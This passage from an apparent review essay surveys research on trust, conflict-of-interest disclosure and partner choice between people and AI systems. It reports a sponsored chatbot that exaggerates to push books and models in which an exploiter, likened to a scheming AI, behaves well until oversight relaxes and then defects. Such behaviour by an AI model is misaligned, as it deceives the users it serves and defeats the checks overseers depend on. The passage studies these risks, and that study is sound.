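This could leave the listener worse off. In an invented example without disclosure, an adviser values an $18 jar at $20 and the estimator believes it, so her guess is $2 too high. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $24 and she takes off $2, so her guess is $4 too high. The estimators in the actual study made a similar mistake. Those who knew about the conflict guessed higher than those who didn't, according to AcaWiki's summary of the study, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

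Increased exaggeration after disclosure doesn't seem to explain why the labels failed in the e-book experiment. The chatbot used nearly the same tactics with and without them, except that it sometimes presented a book's sponsorship as a sign of quality. Disclosure itself may not make a language model exaggerate more, but its operator could still produce that effect by rewriting its instructions whenever labels reduced sales.

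Smith and colleagues mention research in which people felt more pressure to follow advice after learning to distrust it. This problem might be milder with AI advisers than with human ones. A patient who turns down her doctor's suggestion after he admits to receiving a payment may worry that she is accusing him of corruption, but she probably wouldn't worry about insulting a chatbot. If so, disclosure could work better for AI than for people, though the experiments with labels show little sign of this.

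Disclosure may do more good by changing which conflicts of interest advisers accept. In three experiments, Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Similarly, a retailer could turn down commissions in order to advertise its assistant as independent. This depends on customers rewarding independence, or on the retailer believing they will.

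Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites a study which found that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. But a federal law that made drug companies' payments to doctors public had little effect on the average payment and led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors. Companies can adapt to disclosure and keep the influence it was meant to limit.

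Regulators can also restrict the advice directly. Greubel and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act generally requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but not whose interests it serves. They propose that a financial firm's AI should not recommend a product if an equivalent one would always leave the customer with more money, unless the firm can document why the customer is an exception. This rule would have protected the investors in their study whether or not they paid attention to the notice. It would do less for the coffee-machine shopper, because a regulator can't easily prove that she would have preferred machine A.

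### Repeated use and the choice to leave

Each of the three AI experiments took place in a single session. A person who sees the same warning every day may stop noticing it, while someone who has learned what sponsored advice looks like may need fewer warnings. Greubel and colleagues expect that experience could make people either more discerning or more reliant, but these results can't show which.

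Single sessions are also a poor test of the incentive view, because participants couldn't switch to a competitor and sponsors had no future sales to lose. In the DISARM experiment, participants had to send at least seven messages, so even those who wanted to stop had to keep talking to the agent. Outside the laboratory, the most important effect of disclosure may be that people leave, and a small loss of trust could matter a great deal if they can easily switch to another assistant.

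An effective warning could also drive people away from honest systems. Among participants who used DISARM, belief that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests at heart fell from 4.61 before the experiment to 4.18 after it. It hardly changed among the other participants. The researchers did not test DISARM with an honest agent, so the study can't show whether DISARM helps people tell good advisers from bad ones or just makes them warier of both.

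The test proposed earlier, with two equally accurate assistants, could help answer these questions if researchers ran it for several weeks, told people that one assistant had a sponsor, and let them switch freely. If good performance is enough, people should divide their questions about equally between the two. If they care about the difference in goals, they should move to the independent assistant even though the sponsored one has never given them a wrong answer.

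## Trust and partner choice in mixed groups of people and AI systems

Most of the experiments so far have paired one person with one machine. A hybrid society is a population in which people and AI systems interact, choose partners and influence each other. People there can leave a partner who treats them badly. For example, a shopper who can choose among several assistants, and ask friends which ones served them well, depends less on the retailer's assistant. People also carry lessons from one partner to the next, so one assistant's conduct can affect how they treat other assistants or other people. And they rely on shared norms, such as the expectation that someone who has received help will return it.

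People could therefore learn to avoid a misaligned system, but they would first have to trace a bad outcome to the kind of partner that caused it.

### Choosing between people and bots

Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, tested how well people choose partners in three experiments with 975 participants. Each group had five selectors and ten candidates, and in mixed groups half the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o. In every round, a selector met two candidates and could ask both the same question and read their answers. The selector then either kept 10 points or sent them to one candidate, who received 30 and decided how many to return, as in the trust game.

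In the first experiment's mixed groups, bots returned 19.1 points on average and people returned 11.4. The bots' returns also varied less and matched their promises more closely. Yet when the bots were unlabeled, selectors chose them in 41% of rounds and people in 45%.

Message length was a good clue for the selectors, since the bots' messages averaged 120 characters and people's averaged 48. Always choosing the longer reply would have found the most profitable candidate in 76% of rounds, but selectors found that candidate in only 63%, even in the second half of the game.

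Selectors did badly because they mistakenly attributed the bots' generosity to people. They expected 13.7 points from bots, which was 5.4 too low, and 12.8 from people, which was 1.4 too high. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference paper on the first two experiments, reports that selectors' expectations of people were roughly accurate at first, but by the last round they expected 13.7 points from people, who returned 9.7. Dislike of machines doesn't explain the choices in these unlabelled groups, because whether a candidate was a bot made no difference once the researchers accounted for what the selector expected from each candidate.

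In the later experiments, some groups saw an icon showing whether each candidate was a person or a bot.

| Experiment | Labels | Rounds | Chose a bot | Chose a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | All 9 | 41% | 45% |
| 2 | Yes | First 2 of 10 | 36% | 53% |
| 2 | Yes | Last 5 of 10 | 54% | 39% |
| 3 | No | Last 9 of 18 | 50% | 41% |

At first, selectors avoided labelled bots even though they expected no less from them than from people, which looks like the machine penalty again. But the labels also let them track the two kinds of partner separately, and by the second half they preferred bots. The third experiment, with 18 rounds, produced the same reversal. In this longer game, selectors without labels also eventually chose bots more often than people. But as they chose people less often, they tended to keep their points rather than invest in bots. Those with the least accurate expectations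 were the most likely to stop investing.

This result is more hopeful for labels than that of the fifty-round experiment with S++ bots, where the disadvantage of being known as a bot did not shrink significantly. The bots here were much more generous than the human candidates, and selectors could compare the two in every round. However, labels may not always come to favour AI. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) studied groups of three in which two players could reach an agreement. When a player labelled as AI faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI, that player's agreements with the opponent labelled human became less common over the rounds. This could reflect either side's choices.

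### What generous bots imply about misaligned ones

Jiang and colleagues varied the labels but not the bots' goals. They gave the bots the rules of the game and an invented personality but no strategy, and the bots were generous. Five other leading models behaved similarly under the same instructions. The researchers warn that agents built for other objectives may behave differently. Their experiments show that people can learn to prefer a machine that treats them well, but don't show whether people would prefer a machine that is reliable but doesn't treat them well.

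Selectors could also wrongly blame people for what bots do. Suppose half of the candidates are people who return 11 points and half are bots that return 3. A selector who can't tell them apart expects 7 points from any candidate, so she does best to keep her 10. Honest people then lose partners because of the bots. If the candidates were labeled, she could choose a person and earn 11.

A label is less useful when bots differ in how much they return. If half of the bots return 19 points and half return 3, a selector who sees only the word "bot" should expect 11. She would treat generous and exploitative bots alike, unless the label also gave each bot's operator or purpose.

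Partner choice limits how much a self-interested bot can keep, but the bot only has to return more than the other candidates do. A candidate keeps whatever it doesn't return, so a bot that returns 19 points keeps 11. A labelled bot that wanted as much as possible for itself could return 13 and keep 17, and selectors would still be right to choose it over people who return 11, because they would earn more. Selectors would then come to prefer the bot, much as Jiang and colleagues observed, so a preference for AI partners is poor evidence that the AI shares people's goals.

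The protection also depends on how the human competitors respond. In the second experiment's labelled groups, people who lost business to the bots lowered their returns rather than raising them to win it back. This kept up their earnings for the ten rounds. If people kept doing this, a self-interested bot could lower its returns too, because the threat to leave is weaker when the next best partner offers less.

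### Agreement about how to treat machines

People in groups also judge one another by how they treat third parties. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) examined this in five studies with 7,917 participants, reported in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*. In their game, a helper decides whether to split some money equally with a beneficiary who has none. A punisher watches and can give up a quarter of her own money to halve the money of a helper who kept everything. A fourth player, the trustor, learns what the helper or the punisher did, then moves first in a trust game with that player, deciding how much money to send. Bots could play any role except the trustor.

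When asked about giving money to bots, participants disagreed that bots want money (26 out of 100) but agreed that bots act as if they want it (65).

People shared with a human beneficiary 86% of the time and with a bot 59% of the time. Trustors sent 68% of their money to people who had shared with a human and 14% to people who hadn't, a difference of 54 percentage points. When the beneficiary was a bot, the difference was only 36 points, mainly because trustors sent more (27%) to people who hadn't shared.

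A bot that shared with a person gained 45 points of trust, most of what a human gained by sharing. Punishers fined selfish bots about as often as selfish people (42% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance), but they fined only 27% of the people who had refused to share with a bot. Participants therefore seem to have held bots to much the same standard as people, but to have cared less about how people treated bots.

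Trustors may have good reason to reward generous bots somewhat less than generous people. Sharing is evidence of good character only if a selfish player would be less likely to share, and an operator who knows that trustors are watching can program a bot to share while they watch and keep everything afterwards. When trustors explained their decisions, 41% treated a human helper's behaviour as a sign of his character, compared with 31% for a bot. Even so, trustors placed a good deal of trust in the bot after one generous act, although they knew nothing about its goals.

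Makovi and colleagues suspected that trust in mixed groups is weaker because people are unsure which norms apply. In their third study, participants guessed how many others thought helpers should share. The extra trust they said they would give a helper who shared rose by about 2.6 points for every 10-percentage-point increase in the agreement they perceived. These trust decisions were hypothetical, and the link doesn't show that perceived agreement caused the trust.

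Two further studies tested the cause by telling trustors that most people thought helpers should share. The results differ on who benefits. In one study, trustors returned after about a year and read that 93% of participants had endorsed sharing. Bots then gained 55 points of trust by sharing with people, up from 44, but there was no clear benefit for people who shared with bots. In the other, which compared separate groups, people who shared with bots gained 46 points instead of 37, but there was no clear benefit for bots. The researchers left out anyone who didn't believe the message. They couldn't apply this filter to the second study's comparison group, which had received no message, so some of the difference may come from excluding the most sceptical trustors. Agreement about norms probably matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

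### When other people may be using AI

AI can also affect a group without being a member of it, if people suspect that others are taking its advice. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) tested this with a public goods game at the University of Bonn. Four players each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 coins to every player, or 1.6 in total, while each token kept pays its owner one coin. If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 32 coins, and if nobody contributes, each earns 20. But any one player loses 0.6 coins on each token she contributes.

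The main comparison involved 161 people who were not allowed to use AI. Half knew that the same rule applied to the rest of their group, and the other half knew that some members might be using it. The first half contributed 9.5 tokens on average and the second half 7.4, or 22% less. This evidence is not strong, because the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 4.2% in a test for a decrease only, and would be about twice that in a test for a change in either direction.

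A second game gives the finding some support. Each player earned 1.6 coins for every hour contributed by the member who contributed least, so nobody could gain by contributing less than the others. With the possibility of AI advice, effort fell from 12.6 hours to 10.4. Atella-Suri and Kube had expected it to rise, since a good adviser could point out that everyone does best by working hard.

In the public goods game, participants' expectations of what others would contribute hardly changed (7.8 versus 7.3 tokens). The contribution they thought others would consider appropriate changed most clearly, falling from 8.6 tokens to 6.6. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI. These results fit the idea that mixed groups weaken shared norms, but participants reported these beliefs after deciding how much to contribute, so they may have been justifying their choices.

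Participants had good reason to be unsure what an AI would advise. The researchers asked two chatbots for advice on the public goods problem 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing everything 54 times and nothing 43 times. If members of a group consult different assistants, they may not know which norm the group is following.

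The experiment varied only what people knew about others' access to AI. The other players were all human, and nobody's goals changed. The results suggest that AI can reduce cooperation before anyone has seen it do harm. But the research from Konstanz found that people behaved normally when they weren't sure whether an AI was involved. Each group in Bonn played each game only once, so its members couldn't find out whether their suspicions were right.

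### Models in which trust means checking less

The remaining evidence comes from simulations in which programs follow fixed rules and copy whichever rules earn more. The results therefore show what would happen if people behaved that way.

Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, treat trust as a way to save effort. Someone who always copies her partner's last move has to find out what that move was, and with an AI this can take time and expertise. Their trusting player checks every round until her partner has cooperated often enough, say three times in a row. After that she cooperates and checks each round only with probability *p*. If she catches her partner defecting, she goes back to checking every round. The model also includes an exploiter, which cooperates until it has earned her trust and then always defects.

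Suppose she checks with a probability of 10% in each round. The exploiter always gets to defect in the first round, reaches a second with probability 0.9, a third with probability 0.9², and so on. The expected number of rounds in which it exploits her is therefore 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1/0.1 = 10, counting the one in which she catches it. The exploitation could last much longer, since there is a 12% chance that she still hasn't checked after 20 rounds.

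Whether trusting a partner after three rounds is worth the risk depends on how common exploiters are. Suppose a person deals with each partner for up to 50 rounds and leaves if she catches it cheating. She earns $1 from each round of cooperation, loses $1 each time she is cheated and pays 25 cents for each check. With an honest partner, she earns $37.50 if she always checks and about $48.10 if she trusts after three rounds. With an exploiter, she earns $1 if she always checks and loses about $7.90 if she trusts. Compared with always checking, trusting earns her about $10.60 more with an honest partner and $8.90 less with an exploiter, so it pays if at least 46% of partners are honest.

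In the simulations by Han and colleagues, trusting players were the most common type as long as a check used up less than about 30% of the payoff from a round of cooperation. They did best with a moderate amount of checking, because frequent checks used up too much of their payoff and rare ones let exploiters spread. Long relationships helped them, because many rounds of cooperation could make up for a few rounds of exploitation. Exploiters took over when relationships lasted about 20 rounds and the stakes were very high. On this model, people should be most careful with an AI that has served them well in small matters and is about to handle a large one.

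Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, extended the model to other games and to players who sometimes make mistakes. Trusting players remained common despite the exploiters when they kept checking their partners a quarter of the time. Trusting players increased cooperation most in games where defecting was most tempting, such as the prisoner's dilemma. In Stag Hunt, where the best response to cooperation is to cooperate, they increased it little unless players made mistakes.

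Mistakes made trust more useful because a player who doesn't check the other's move can't retaliate against it. If two players copy each other's last move, one accidental defection can lead them to retaliate repeatedly. A trusting player often misses the accident and continues to cooperate. Trust kept its advantage at error rates of up to 10%. Reducing checking from 25% of rounds to 4% raised cooperation in Stag Hunt and in the Snowdrift game, which resembles Chicken, but lowered it in the prisoner's dilemma. At 4%, an exploiter would go undetected for 25 rounds on average if the relationship lasted long enough.

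Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to a scheming AI, one that appears to share human goals during training and pursues its own once oversight relaxes. Their model is pessimistic in assuming that exploiters know exactly when trust begins, but optimistic in assuming that a check always reveals the truth. Checking the coffee-machine assistant's statements would not always do so. If a check exposes a misaligned partner only one time in five, someone who checks 10% of the time will need 50 rounds on average to catch it. Checking more often helps only if checks have some chance of exposing the partner.

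### Users who check and users who don't

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a population of users and a population of AI developers. A developer offers either a safe system, which costs more to make, or an unsafe one, which risks a penalty. Users either always adopt the system, never adopt it, or adopt it depending on what their checks reveal. The conflict is similar to the one with a misaligned system, because the developer can profit from a version that serves the user less well, although unsafe and misaligned are not quite the same.

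In the paper's main example, a developer earns 4 in each round in which a user adopts its system. Safety costs the developer 0.5 a round, and the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.1. If users never check, a safe developer earns 3.5 a round and an unsafe one earns 3.9. If users check and leave after a bad first round out of ten, the unsafe developer averages 0.39 a round. Safety is more profitable as long as at least about 11% of adopters check, and the adopters who don't check also benefit.

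That benefit can also cause safety to break down. Once every developer is safe, users who check gain nothing by it, and they may copy those who don't. When too few users still check, unsafe systems become profitable again. In the simulations with this weak penalty, developers stayed safe when checking was a small burden on users. A moderate burden led to cycles of safety and exploitation, and a very large one ended with unsafe systems that nobody used. Safety withstood a larger burden when the simulated programs learned from their own experience and kept experimenting, because some of them always went on checking.

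Everyone using safe systems without checking them is a stable outcome only if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety. With a smaller penalty, the model can also settle where developers provide unsafe systems and everyone adopts them, but only if users are still better off with an unsafe system than with none. Similarly, the coffee-machine shopper is better off with machine B than with nothing. The model supports the view that good performance can keep people using a system that doesn't serve them best.

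Developers in this model are either safe or unsafe from the start, so one bad experience is enough to warn a user who checks. A developer that behaved well until users relaxed would be harder to discipline, and the 11% figure would be too low.

### AI that helps everyone and AI that helps only cooperators

An AI could also change how people treat one another. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) simulated people playing one-round prisoner's dilemmas in a population that included AI agents. "Samaritan" agents always cooperated. "Discriminatory" agents, which could read people's intentions perfectly, cooperated only with people who were cooperating. People sometimes copied others, and were more likely to copy those who earned more.

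Suppose that a player who cooperates loses 1 and her partner gains 2. A person then earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whether her partner is a Samaritan or another person. Samaritans therefore can't make cooperation the more profitable choice, but they give people more cooperators to copy. Discriminatory agents mirror whoever they meet, so they give people no independent example. They do reward cooperation, because a cooperator earns 1 from them and a defector earns nothing. If they make up a share *α* of the population, cooperating instead of defecting changes a person's average earnings by 2*α* − 1, which is positive when *α* is above one half.

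For Samaritans, the answer depends on how strongly people copy success, which the model measures by *β*. When defecting earns 1 more, a cooperator who compares herself with a defector is *e*^*β* times as likely to switch as a defector who compares himself with a cooperator. When nearly everyone cooperates, a remaining defector meets almost only cooperators, but only the humans among them, a share 1 − *α* of the population, can switch to defecting. Cooperation therefore holds if (1 − *α*)*e*^*β* is below 1, which requires *α* to be above 1 − *e*^(−*β*). The table shows the share of AI agents that would lead everyone in a very large population to cooperate.

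| How strongly people copy success (*β*) | Samaritan AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |

This agrees with the main result of Booker and colleagues, that Samaritans do more good when people are slow to copy success, and Discriminatory agents do more good when people copy it quickly. Below these thresholds, Samaritans still keep some people cooperating, but in this example Discriminatory agents keep none.

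The paper also defines a "Malicious" AI that always defects. With these payoffs, people lose exactly as much by cooperating among Malicious agents as among Samaritans, but they have different agents to copy. A misaligned system could therefore reduce cooperation between people without changing how much they lose by cooperating.

Other simulations suggest that an AI's role in a game matters as well as its generosity. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026), some players propose how to divide a sum and others receive the proposals. When simulated people had only a weak tendency to copy successful players, a single AI receiver was enough to make human proposers and receivers fully fair, while a single AI proposer made only the human proposers fully fair. This is probably because a receiver who rejects unfair offers makes them unprofitable. Yasseri and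 colleagues also describe a 2026 model by Hintze and Adami in which agents that mimicked other players made cooperation easier to establish in a public goods game.

People may not copy machines as these models assume. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, human candidates saw what their competitors had returned at the end of each round, and the bots' generosity was getting them selected in the labelled groups. Yet people hardly imitated the bots' behaviour or writing style. The design may partly explain this, since the games lasted at most 18 rounds and selectors couldn't recognise individuals, so a single candidate who returned more would have gained no personal reputation for it. But if people are equally slow to copy machines elsewhere, generous AI will spread cooperation less than the Samaritan model predicts, and a Malicious AI will spread defection less.
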